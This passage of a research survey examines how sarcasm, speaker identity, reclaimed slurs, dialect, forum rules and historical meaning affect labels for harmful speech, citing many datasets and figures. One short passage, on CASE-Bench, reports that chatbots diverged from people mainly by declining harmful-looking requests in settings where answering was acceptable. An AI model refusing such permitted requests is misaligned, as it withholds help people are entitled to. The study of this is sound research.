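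Some sarcasm labels come from hashtags or from the posts' authors, but others come from outside annotators, who have no direct evidence of what the author intended. They rely on their own sense of what people say sincerely, which varies between cultures. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes an experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled. The linguists disagreed with the Americans more than annotators of the same nationality disagreed among themselves. Despite their training, the linguists also disagreed with one another more than the Americans did.

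Researchers can collect thousands of tweets tagged #sarcasm, or Reddit comments ending in "/s", without paying anyone to read them. Authors add these tags themselves, but a tag doesn't always show sarcastic intent. Someone who writes "#sarcasm annoys me!" is only talking about sarcasm. Authors may also add a tag mainly when they fear that readers will miss the joke, which would make tagged sarcasm unrepresentative. The bigger problem is that dataset builders often treat untagged posts as sincere, although much sarcasm has no tag. When Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for examples of their own sarcastic tweets, none of the tweets in the resulting dataset contained the usual tags.

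Annotators' labels also conflict with the hashtags on the same posts. For one older dataset, annotators labelled tweets after any sarcasm hashtags had been removed. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 1,832 of these tweets, of which 831 had originally carried such a hashtag. The annotators had labelled 486 of those 831 (58%) as not sarcastic. Some of the 831 may have used the hashtag to discuss sarcasm rather than to mark it, but most probably did not.

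The third method is to ask authors. For iSarcasm, Oprea and Magdy asked each participant for links to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had already posted. Participants also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it sincerely, which made it harder to invent an answer. The dataset has 4,484 tweets, 777 of them sarcastic.

Authors know what they meant, but they may misremember it, and they choose which tweets to offer. For iSarcasm, a linguist also read each sarcastic tweet with its explanation and rejected those whose explanations were unclear or unjustified. Participants submitted 1,236 sarcastic tweets and 3,708 sincere ones, but the final dataset lacks 459 of the sarcastic tweets and only one of the sincere ones. The linguist probably rejected most of the 459, because removing whole submissions that failed the quality checks would have removed many more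 sincere tweets. The dataset therefore contains intended sarcasm that an expert found convincing, and omits more than a third of the tweets that authors called sarcastic.

### How well outsiders recover what authors meant

Oprea and Magdy then tested whether outside annotators could recover the authors' labels. They measured this with the F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really are sarcastic) and recall (the share of sarcastic posts that get flagged):

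F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose authors meant ten tweets sarcastically. An annotator flags five tweets as sarcastic, and four of those are among the ten. Precision is 4/5, or 0.8, and recall is 4/10, or 0.4. The F-score is 0.53, below the ordinary average of 0.6, because the formula penalises a gap between precision and recall. The score does not count sincere tweets that the annotator correctly left unflagged.

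In the real test, three annotators judged each tweet and the majority decided. The published counts cover 459 tweets, not all 4,484:

| | Annotators: sarcastic | Annotators: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The annotators flagged 111 tweets as sarcastic, but only 61 were intended that way, a precision of 0.55. They found 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, a recall of 0.70. Their F-score was 0.616, well above the 0.32 that flagging every tweet would score.

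Oprea and Magdy also tried seven classifiers from around 2018 on the same tweets. The best scored 0.364, hardly better than flagging every tweet as sarcastic, and two scored slightly worse than flagging everything would. The best classifier had scored 0.874 on a large collection labelled by hashtag. Part of this gap arises because more than half of the hashtag collection is sarcastic, so flagging all of it would score about 0.72. Even so, the classifier had clearly learned something about tagged sarcasm that was of little use for the examples that writers had supplied themselves.

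The annotators' score of 0.616 doesn't show how many of their mistakes came from missing context. Oprea and Magdy chose annotators of the same gender and country to reduce cultural disagreement, but don't mention showing them any surrounding conversation. Seeing the threads might have made the sarcasm clear in some posts but not in others.

A later dataset, the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, gave readers the same information about the situation as the writers had. In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) asked 188 people to imagine short scenes with a friend or colleague called Steve and type a reply. In one scene, Steve gives you a watering can although you don't own a plant, and one person replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." After finishing all their replies, the writers rated how sarcastic each one was, from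 1 to 6. Another 872 people then read the scenes and rated the replies on the same scale.

Overall, authors rated 31% of the replies as sarcastic, and outsiders rated 34% as sarcastic. The outsiders agreed only moderately with one another. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.46 and 0.56 in the study's two rounds. The outsiders knew the whole situation but nothing about the person replying, so they had to guess whether that person might really want an outdoor shower.

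Jang and Frassinelli also trained classifiers on both sets of labels. Those trained and tested on outsiders' labels always did better than those trained and tested on authors' labels. When it also read the scenes, BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, scored 0.73 with outsiders' labels and 0.68 with authors' labels. This is probably because the outsiders judged from the same text that the classifier saw, while the authors also knew what they had been thinking.

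### What the preceding conversation adds

Sarcasm often depends on the post it answers, so classifiers should detect it better when they also see that parent post. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with LSTMs, neural networks that process text one word at a time. On posts from debate forums, the F-score for sarcasm rose from 0.671 without the parent post to 0.733 with it. On tweets, it rose from 0.652 to 0.763.

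The gain on tweets looks less impressive beside the results of a stronger network that learned which sentences to weight most. It scored 0.746 from the target tweet alone and 0.764 with the preceding tweets. On forum posts, adding the parent comment lowered the score of simpler classifiers based on word lists and punctuation from 0.661 to 0.626. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a model should process the two posts separately before comparing them, because mixing their words too early can obscure the contrast between them.

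That may help explain why context raised the F-score by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, where Jang and Frassinelli simply joined each scene to its reply. The dataset's design probably limited the gain too, because it has only 72 scenes, each with 60 or 128 different replies. The scene with Steve's watering can may make sarcasm more likely in general, but it is the same for every reply, so it gives little help in telling which replies are sarcastic.

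The source of the labels also matters. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network on Reddit comments that their writers had marked "/s" and tested it on forum posts that annotators had labelled. It scored 0.637 without the parent comment and 0.623 with it. Context had helped within each dataset, but not when the network was trained on intended sarcasm and tested on perceived sarcasm. The datasets also differed in topic, so the labels may not fully explain the result.

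According to *RAM-SD* (2026), large language models now give the best results on sarcasm, but they are still sensitive to the wording of the prompt and have trouble with cultural nuance. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) concludes that making models larger does not by itself ensure that they recognise sarcasm that depends on culture or context.

The sound of speech is another clue to sarcasm, and a written post lacks it even when the whole thread is available. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025), adding sound to text and video raised the F-score from 0.674 to 0.747 on one dataset and from 0.646 to 0.733 on another. The experiment didn't vary the conversation, so it doesn't measure how much a current model would gain from reading the parent comment.

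### What an author's history adds

An author's earlier posts can reveal beliefs that the thread doesn't, as they did with the comment about Cruz. They can also show whether someone is habitually sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, took this idea to an extreme by building models that never read the tweet they were classifying. These models saw only a numerical summary of the author's earlier tweets, from which the researchers had removed any sarcasm hashtags. Other models saw both the history and the tweet. These are the best F-scores of each kind:

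| What the model saw | Hashtag labels (27,177 tweets) | Annotators' labels (701 tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.863 | 0.711 |
| Author's history only | 0.922 | 0.546 |
| Both | 0.934 | 0.739 |

With hashtag labels, a model given the author's history but not the tweet beat one given the tweet. History alone predicted annotators' labels poorly, and the model that had scored 0.922 on hashtag labels scored only 0.478 on these. This is to be expected, because an author's habits and opinions directly affect whether they write something sarcastic and tag it, but can affect the labels of annotators who haven't seen the author's history only through what shows in the tweet.

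To check that the labels were responsible, Oprea and Magdy took the 701 tweets that annotators had labelled and relabelled them by hashtag. The scores of the history-only models rose from between 0.46 and 0.55 to between 0.77 and 0.83. The tweets and authors stayed the same, but the share labelled sarcastic rose from 27% to 58%. If the scores are for the sarcastic class, as in iSarcasm, flagging every tweet as sarcastic would have scored about 0.43 before the change and 0.73 after it. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the new balance of classes. The test portion also had only 62 tweets.

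The result on the larger hashtag dataset is harder to dismiss, but a model that sees only an author's history can't distinguish their jokes from their sincere remarks. It must be recognising the kind of person who posts tagged sarcasm. That is useful background for judging an ambiguous post, though a label based on it would reflect the author's reputation more than the post.

*Perceived and Intended Sarcasm Detection with Graph Attention Networks* (Plepi and Flek, 2021) used a dataset of intended and perceived sarcasm, labelled from replies that pointed out that an earlier tweet was sarcastic. The sarcasm counted as intended if the tweet's author wrote the reply, and as perceived if another user did. BERT scored 0.699 from the tweets alone and 0.734 with a summary of each author's history. A model that also used the surrounding conversation and the connections between users reached 0.842.

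That model mislabelled about 15% of intended sarcasm and 20% of perceived sarcasm. Plepi and Flek suggest that author history is less useful for perceived sarcasm because perception depends on the reader. That is plausible, but the error rates don't establish it because they come from the finished model, and the researchers don't report how much history reduced the errors for each type. The model also had twice as many examples of intended sarcasm to learn from.

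Some of the conversation they used would not exist yet when a moderator first sees a post, including replies from people who took the joke seriously. Such replies often prompt the author to explain the joke. Without them, the score fell from 0.842 to 0.814.

If authors' histories help to predict what they mean, readers' histories might help to predict what they perceive. Oprea and Magdy raised this possibility in 2019, and a competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus. Teams had to predict each annotator's ratings. The winning system gave a large language model as many of that annotator's earlier ratings as would fit in its prompt. Its predictions were off by an average of about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for always guessing the most common rating.

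When the winning team removed parts of its system one at a time, it found that the annotators' earlier ratings accounted for large gains and their demographic details for almost none. Another team found nationality and ethnicity useful, but with a smaller model. Readers' judgements of sarcasm therefore reflect fairly stable personal habits, not just noise around the author's intention, and a majority vote discards those habits. However, the competition tested only annotators whose ratings were also in the training data, so its results are weak evidence of how a new reader would react.

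### How sarcasm errors become harm errors

When a joke is about something harmful, a labeller who misses the sarcasm also gets the harm label wrong. The pandemic comments that Ljubešić and colleagues studied include "Drink disinfectant….the President swears by it!" Taken literally, this advice could kill someone. In April 2020, the US president wondered aloud whether injecting disinfectant might treat COVID-19, and readers who remember this will probably conclude that the comment is mocking him.

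Menini and colleagues give a similar example from Twitter. One user reports that a university trustee says he is not "totally out" of sympathy for the victims of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach convicted of abusing children. Another replies, "Yeah. Those damn victims...they're the worst!" and pretends to shake a fist. Annotators who see only the reply may label it as abuse of the victims, although the writer is mocking the trustee and is on the victims' side.

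In both cases, missing the sarcasm makes a harmless post look harmful. An annotator can also mistake a sincere, harmful post for sarcasm and label it harmless. The disinfectant comment, for example, could be a sincere recommendation in a group that promotes disinfectant as a cure. A supporter of the coach could sincerely write much the same complaint about victims.

The iSarcasm annotators missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets and saw sarcasm in 13% of the sincere ones. Jang and Frassinelli put the usual share of sarcasm at 8–12%. If 10% of posts were sarcastic, annotators with the same error rates would, in every 1,000 posts, miss about 30 sarcastic ones and wrongly see sarcasm in about 120 sincere ones. Most of these posts would have nothing to do with harm. But giving people the benefit of the doubt whenever they might be joking would probably excuse quite a few who meant what they wrote.

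Annotators who miss sarcasm can also mistake a hostile post for a friendly one. The linguist who checked iSarcasm classified 324 of the 777 sarcastic tweets as criticism of the person addressed, and another 82 as mockery that pretended to support someone. In one, the writer thanks an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing where, the writer explained, the author had berated them. The tweet is hardly abusive, but a bully can use the same technique, and an annotator who sees only the thanks will find nothing to flag.

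### Whether the effect matters more than the intention

Someone might object that a label for harm should not depend on what the author meant. Anyone who follows a post's advice to drink disinfectant will be poisoned, even if the author was joking. Intentions are also hard to verify, and people who get into trouble for a post can always claim it was sarcastic. The usual definition of toxicity already refers to an effect, which is driving people out of a discussion. Oprea and Magdy similarly recommend using intended sarcasm to study people's opinions and perceived sarcasm to detect hate speech.

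Authors and annotators disagreed about 76 of the 459 iSarcasm tweets, so a dataset that used the annotators' labels would differ from one that used the authors' labels on about 17% of tweets.

The objection is a good reason to care about readers, but it doesn't justify showing annotators a post alone. Most people who read the reply about the victims probably saw the trustee's remark too. Even a careful annotator needs that context to judge the reply's effect on those readers.

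Some posts reach readers without their context, because people share screenshots and search engines can link straight to a single comment. A context-free label is then a reasonable estimate of how the post will come across. Even a small chance that somebody will take the disinfectant comment literally might justify hiding it.

A post's effect also depends partly on the author's intention, because readers respond to what they think the author meant. One abuse survivor who recognises the joke about victims may feel supported by it, while another may understand it and still find it painful. The competition results suggest that these differences between readers are partly predictable, so a single average label could hide a group of people whom the post reliably hurts.

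For some decisions, the author's intention matters more than the post's effect. A researcher who wants to know how many people believed in drinking disinfectant must not count those who were ridiculing the idea. A platform might reasonably hide the disinfectant comment in case someone acts on it, but also suspending the author for promoting a dangerous cure would punish a critic of that cure.

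## How speaker, audience and community change what counts as harm

A thread shows what a comment is replying to, but often not who wrote it, whom they were writing to or what the forum allows. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An older sibling planning a surprise present might send this to a 13-year-old, and so might an adult stranger who wants to cut the child off from their parents. Annotators can only tell the two messages apart if they know something about the sender.

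### One sentence in three settings

*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard way to record a statement's context. A COBRA frame pairs the statement with short free-text descriptions of the situation, the speaker's identity and the listener's identity. An identity can be a social role, such as "a teacher", or a demographic group.

The frame then explains the statement in seven parts: the speaker's intention, the group the statement targets, the difference in power between speaker and target, the implied meaning, the target's likely feelings, the target's likely later thoughts or actions, and the kind of offence, if any.

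Their main example is "your English is very good". Here it is in two settings from the paper and a third, invented one:

| Situation | Speaker | Listener | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation at work | White man | Non-white colleague | Insult |
| English class | Teacher | Student learning English | Sincere compliment |
| Group chat, after a spelling mistake | Friend | Friend, also a native speaker | Teasing |

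In the first setting, the man may well intend a compliment. But his remark implies that non-white people aren't native English speakers, so his colleague may feel hurt and start avoiding him. The frame records the intention and the effect separately, while a single toxicity label merges them.

The three context entries can still leave out the most important context. The remark is insulting largely because the colleague probably grew up speaking English. If he had started learning it six months ago and had asked people to correct his grammar, the remark would be kind, even though the three entries could be the same.

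### How people and models handled the frames

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, write contexts and explanations for statements that another model had generated, producing 32,582 frames. Three crowd workers checked each frame in the samples. At least two of them found the context plausible for 92% of statements and the explanation likely in 97% of cases. These checks show that the frames make sense to people, but not that anyone has said such things in such settings.

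For a harder test, the team collected 1,000 remarks from a website where people report microaggressions, small and often unintended slights. They had GPT-3.5 write one setting in which each remark would offend and one in which it wouldn't, and it produced both for 982 of them. For instance, "CAN YOU HEAR ME?" is harmless from a caller on the phone but offensive from a male manager to a female subordinate in the same room.

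Three annotators rated each remark in both settings. The final test contains only the 172 of 982 remarks that all three called offensive in one setting and harmless in the other. So a change of setting can reverse people's judgement of the same words, but all three annotators agreed on the reversal for only 18% of the remarks, even though the settings were written to produce it.

Annotators tended to find remarks more offensive at work and less offensive among family. Workplaces made up 27.5% of the more offensive settings and 5.8% of the less offensive ones, while family settings made up 2.9% and 11.4%, respectively. GPT-3.5 wrote the settings, so these figures partly reflect which settings the model associates with offence.

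The researchers also trained their own model, CHARM, on the frames. The last column below follows from the precision and recall they report:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless uses called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| CHARM, medium, without the setting | 50.0% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, with the setting | 55.2% | 89% |
| CHARM, medium, with the setting | 66.5% | 66% |
| CHARM, large, with the setting | 71.4% | 54% |

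The model that was not given the setting had to score 50%, because it labelled both copies of a remark the same way when one was harmless and the other offensive. The models that were given the setting flagged nearly all the offensive uses, but they still labelled most of the harmless ones offensive. These models are several years old, and current ones may do much better.

### Reclaimed slurs

The speaker's identity matters even more with reclaimed slurs. "Queer" was once mainly an insult, but it is now in the name of Queer in AI, an organisation for LGBTQ+ people who work on artificial intelligence. People agree much less about other slurs, and a slur's acceptability can change over decades.

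Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied the f-word, the n-word and the b-word, slurs used against LGBTQ+ people, Black people and women respectively. They chose 100 texts for each slur from Twitter and older hate-speech datasets. Annotators from the targeted communities judged the texts, six each for the f-word and the n-word and nine for the b-word.

The annotators said whether each use was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and what kind of reclamation it showed, if any. They also answered one question twice: would they want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if its author belonged to the targeted group, and would they if the author didn't? Krippendorff's alpha was low throughout:

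| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions together | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Chance and colleagues conclude that annotators agreed slightly more about reporting when they assumed an in-group author, but their figures (an alpha of 0.18, against 0.15 for an outsider) combine all three slurs. Only the n-word follows that pattern, and agreement on the other two was higher when annotators assumed an outsider.

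The alpha of −0.06 may not mean that people disagreed much. If annotators each wanted to report 95% of the n-word texts when an outsider wrote them, and their exceptions fell at random, two annotators would agree about 90% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance, would be about zero. The paper doesn't give the actual share, though other results suggest it was high. Perspective, the toxicity scorer, gave every n-word text at least 0.40 for identity attack. On average, its scores were within 0.14 of the share of annotators who would report the text from an outsider, but 0.42 away from the share who would report it from a Black author.

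Disagreement about whether a slur is reclaimed is harder to explain away. Annotators were unanimous on only 3–7% of texts, and in almost all of those they agreed that the slur was not reclaimed.

Annotators couldn't work out what a text meant from the author's group alone. Some texts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, and some used the b-word for a dog. One reader took "lemonade moment" in a tweet as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

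People who share a group label can also relate to a slur differently. In an interview, one trans annotator said they didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as a word for gay men who aren't trans. A dataset that recorded this annotator as "in-group" for a slur against LGBTQ+ people would be accurate but misleading.

Identity and intention affect what annotators count as harm, but giving annotators this information doesn't make them agree. For the f-word and the n-word, annotators tended to report fewer texts when they imagined an in-group author, yet they still disagreed about which ones to report. Seeing the thread would probably have settled some cases, such as the lemonade tweet, but annotators would still have differed in how much hostility they were willing to accept from a member of their own community.

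These results come from only 21 people. The researchers recruited them through professional networks in AI, did not train them for the task, and don't claim that they represent the three communities. With six annotators, one unusual person can also change alpha considerably.

### When annotators agree about the speaker's role

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) found much more agreement. They started with tweets in which non-binary users had apparently used a slur without hostility. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight LGBTQ+ slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting posts were harmful, with two judging each post.

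The two annotators called 15.5% of posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. They agreed with each other 83% of the time for in-group authors and 69.5% for outsiders.

Dorn and colleagues' instructions probably explain part of the difference from Chance and colleagues' results. They gave annotators 11 criteria for harm, nine of which apply only to outsiders. Under these rules, a post that "negatively stereotypes a minority" is harmful only if its writer is not a member of that minority. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 posts on which the two annotators gave opposite answers. Chance and colleagues asked for personal opinions on a more varied set of texts, so they measured how far people agree without such rules.

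Under the annotators' instructions, an outsider's post was harmful if it used a slur "in a pejorative way". The researchers had picked tweets that didn't seem to do this, yet the annotators still objected to many of the ones by outsiders. They were more lenient when an outsider was quoting or discussing a slur, or objecting to someone else's use of it. Otherwise, they mostly treated an outsider's use of the word as harmful in itself.

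A single label assigned without context can't capture both how a post is judged when its author is in the group and how it is judged when the author is not. If half of such posts came from in-group authors, labelling every post harmful would be wrong about 51% of the time, and labelling none harmful would be wrong about 49%.

Dorn and colleagues also told three language models from 2023 that each post's author was in the group. None had an F-score above 0.39, compared with about 0.27 for flagging every post. With worked examples, the best model reached 0.53, but the annotators judged 60% of the posts it flagged to be harmless.

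Software can mislabel playful insults as harmful even when they contain no slurs. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often insult each other affectionately, partly as practice for dealing with real hostility.

### The post's setting and the annotator's background

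The setting of a post is easy to confuse with the background of the person labelling it. If a post compliments a colleague's good English, researchers can tell every annotator whether the colleague is a native speaker by adding that part of the setting to the annotation item. An annotator's background includes whether they have ever received that compliment themselves. Researchers can record this experience or recruit different annotators, but they can't give someone the experience by adding a line to the item.

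*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) measured how annotators' labels varied with their identities and their answers to questions about racism, free speech and politics. According to Sabadin and colleagues, its main result was that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Showing these annotators the thread might correct some misunderstandings, but it wouldn't change their beliefs.

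In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared annotators who belonged to the group a post was about with annotators who didn't. Their 828 annotators, all in the United States, rated machine-written posts about eight groups from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). Each post received three ratings from in-group annotators and three from outsiders.

In-group annotators and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Some of this is rater noise, but in most disagreements outsiders saw harm where in-group annotators didn't, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

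The researchers then changed the setting as well, by having GPT-4o, another language model, write a comment before each post and a reply after it, once to make a harmless conversation and once to make a harmful one. Discarding the poor conversations left 4,302 posts with context, which annotators also rated.

Annotators labelled 40% of posts toxic both with and without the added conversation, but only because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Labels tended to move towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and towards non-toxic for the other five groups. Context also brought the labels of in-group and outside annotators closer together on posts about Asian and Black people, but pushed them further apart on posts about the other six groups. Since GPT-4o wrote a kind and an unkind conversation for each post, the 40% doesn't predict the share that annotators would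 label toxic in real threads. The experiment does show that context doesn't reliably remove differences between annotators.

Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group labels should be the gold standard. A model they trained on in-group labels was 75.2% accurate, compared with 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% for one trained on both. But the 669 test posts also had in-group labels, which favoured the first model, and its lead over the model trained on both is two posts. In-group annotators are probably the best available judges of how a post affects the people it is about, but given the disagreement that Chance and colleagues found, it would be rash to assume that three of them represent their community.

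### Telling annotators the dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) kept the text the same and changed what annotators knew about its author. They studied African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people use. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in that dialect.

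Training data seems partly responsible for classifiers mislabelling African American English as offensive. In two widely used Twitter datasets, tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). A classifier trained on one of these datasets flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users.

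The correlations alone don't prove that annotators misread the dialect, because the sampled tweets in one dialect might have been ruder. To test this, the researchers had different workers judge 1,351 tweets in three conditions, with five workers per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, which software had estimated from its words, and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race directly.

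These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| What workers knew | Could offend someone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Workers could also answer "maybe", which the researchers counted as half a yes when they compared averages. The fall in the first column was significant in both conditions, but the fall in the second column was significant only when workers considered the author's race.

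This is good evidence that annotators' assumptions about the author affect their labels, but weaker evidence that the new labels were better. Sap and colleagues had no independent judgement of which tweets were offensive, and 75% of the workers who gave their race were white. The researchers acknowledge that workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Some workers probably realised that "his ass" just meant "him", but others may have excused a hostile tweet because they thought its author was Black.

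### When a forum's rules decide

Forums also differ in what they allow. Crude jokes about a losing team might be much of the appeal of a sports forum, but moderators of a support group for the team's players would probably remove the same jokes.

Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, studied community rules on Reddit, where each forum has its own volunteer moderators. They found about 20,000 comments that moderators had removed for breaking a rule they cited, and matched them with 32,000 conversations, from the same posts, in which moderators hadn't intervened. The dataset covers 3,200 forums and stores each removed comment with its thread, its forum and the rule it broke.

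Only 55% of the removed comments broke rules about incivility or hate speech. Others were spam, off topic or in the wrong format. For example, the paper includes "Here's my referral code!", which would be normal in a forum for sharing discounts, but which moderators elsewhere would remove as advertising. "Removed" is therefore a poor substitute for "harmful" as a label. But rules and harm overlap, because forums differed greatly in how strictly they enforced civility.

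The best model, which could use the conversation and the forum's name, reached an F-score of 0.786. Park and colleagues describe this as a 50% improvement over methods that ignore context. One of those methods was Perspective's toxicity score, which isn't designed to detect rule violations such as posting a referral code. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from training on a wider range of rules rather than from context.

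Forums also share many norms. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) studies 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 forums. The researchers trained a classifier for each forum to predict what its moderators would remove, then looked at comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers predicted would be removed. These included misogynistic slurs, racist and homophobic hate speech, personal attacks and abuse of moderators. Knowing the forum would seldom change the label on such comments. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) counts only violations of these shared norms, and acknowledges that it misses comments that break only a local rule.

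Storing a forum's written rules doesn't fully capture how its moderators apply them. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), models had to name the rule a comment broke or say that it broke none. Always answering "none" would score 50%. A model called Jev-compact scored 53.6% when given all the rules, and 58.2% when given only those that moderators had applied to similar comments in the same forum.

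That improvement came entirely from flagging fewer acceptable comments as violations. The model correctly cleared 87.6% of acceptable comments, up from 63.2%, but it identified the right rule for only 28.7% of violations, down from 43.9%. *The Gray Area* (2026) documents that even moderators disagree about some removals, so perfect scores may be impossible.

Language models may also keep applying the standards from their training when given different ones. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether requests were safe. Explaining unfamiliar slang raised their average F-score by 0.06, but the models mostly didn't follow a safety policy that conflicted with their training. *GMP* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in more than 20 models. Labels for a forum with unusual rules may therefore reflect the model's training instead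 of those rules.

### The setting of a request to a chatbot

Whether a chatbot should answer a request also depends on the setting. Instructions for picking a lock are reasonable to give to a student on a locksmithing course, but not to someone standing outside a stranger's house.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CASE-Bench* with 450 requests that looked harmful. They wrote a safe and an unsafe setting for each request, using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges whether sharing information is appropriate by who sends it, who receives it and under what conditions. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations of request and setting, far more than in most of the experiments on posts, so one or two unusual annotators could rarely change the majority label.

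The setting had a large effect on people's judgements (p < 0.0001). The researchers wrote the settings to have this effect, so the result shows how much context can matter, not how often it does in ordinary use. They made an exception for crimes involving children, which they labelled unsafe in every setting.

*CASE-Bench*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, covers seven models from around 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority of annotators on 89% of items, and GPT-4o on 78%. According to Sun and colleagues, commercial models differed from people mainly in the safe settings, where people thought it was fine to answer.

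Caution is easier to defend in a chatbot than in an annotator, though, because a chatbot usually has only the user's word for the setting, which the annotators could take as given. For example, a burglar can claim to be studying locksmithing.

### Whether identity information leads to stereotyping

Telling an annotator that an author is Black may lead them to judge the post by what they believe about Black people. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such information can sometimes strengthen annotators' biases instead of suppressing them. Zhou and colleagues also worry that generic labels such as "a Black woman" can encourage people to treat all members of a group as alike.

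The dialect experiment doesn't rule out stereotyping as a reason for the lower offensiveness ratings. An annotator who understands a tweet will rate it as less offensive, but so will one who thinks Black people are always rude and don't mind rudeness. The second annotator would also excuse real abuse, much of it aimed at other Black users.

But people and models can still guess identity when it is withheld. In one of Zhou and colleagues' frames, a professor tells a student, "Wow! You're so articulate!!" The frame doesn't mention race, yet GPT-3.5 generated the explanation that the remark implied people of colour are not usually articulate. Perspective's scores for the n-word fit the assumption that the author is an outsider much better than the assumption that they are Black. A label made without context can therefore also depend on a stereotype, which is harder to notice because nobody wrote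 the assumption down.

More specific information should reduce the problem. Annotators learn more about a remark from "the listener's manager" or "a friend who has just made the same joke" than from the speaker's race, and have less room to rely on stereotypes. When a judgement depends on group membership, researchers can copy Chance and colleagues and ask annotators for one answer assuming an in-group author and another assuming an outsider, so nobody has to find out who the author is. Chance and colleagues oppose using software to predict the author's identity, which they say would support surveillance. Recording even a correct identity can put the author at risk.

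### Whether it creates a double standard

A single standard can often justify allowing one person to say something and punishing another for the same words, though this can seem unfair. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, "Thats a good girl" is harmless from a parent praising their daughter and offensive from a male boss to an employee. Only the boss has broken a rule against talking down to colleagues, even though that rule applies to everyone.

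Reclaimed slurs are different, because many people think outsiders shouldn't use them even with good intentions. Both people Chance and colleagues interviewed about the n-word said only Black people should use it. Dorn and colleagues' criteria go further and excuse members of a minority who attack or stereotype it. This double standard could leave some people unprotected, such as a trans woman harassed with a slur by another trans woman. The annotators seem to have been stricter than the criteria, since in the in-group posts they called harmful, the author had often applied the slur to someone else.

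If a platform ignores who is speaking, banning a slur silences the people who have reclaimed it, and allowing it exposes them to its original use as an insult. People who accept that reclaimed slurs are harmless among friends can still reasonably prefer a ban, because moderators often can't tell who is speaking and anyone can pretend to belong to a group.

A dataset can record that five of six annotators would report a post from an outsider, but only one of six would report the same post from a member of the group. Each platform can then decide whether its rules should treat the two authors differently.

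## How the passage of time changes a label

A post's date can matter as much as its author or its forum. In 1592 Andrew Willet, a Protestant writer, complained of his religious opponents, "They are the foxes that destroy the lords vineyard." Protestants of the time often used "foxes" as a hateful name for their opponents, according to *Towards Detecting Lexical Change of Hate Speech in Historical Data* (Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues, 2023), a study of English religious pamphlets. Without the date, an annotator might take the word literally.

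### Three dates and two questions

A labelled text has three dates: when its author wrote it, when annotators labelled it and when someone uses the label. The gap between the first two causes mistakes like the one about wildlife, because annotators may not know what a word meant to its original readers. The gap between labelling and use can make a correct label misleading. For example, a classifier that learned from Willet's pamphlet that "foxes" is a hateful word might flag a farmer's post about foxes killing hens.

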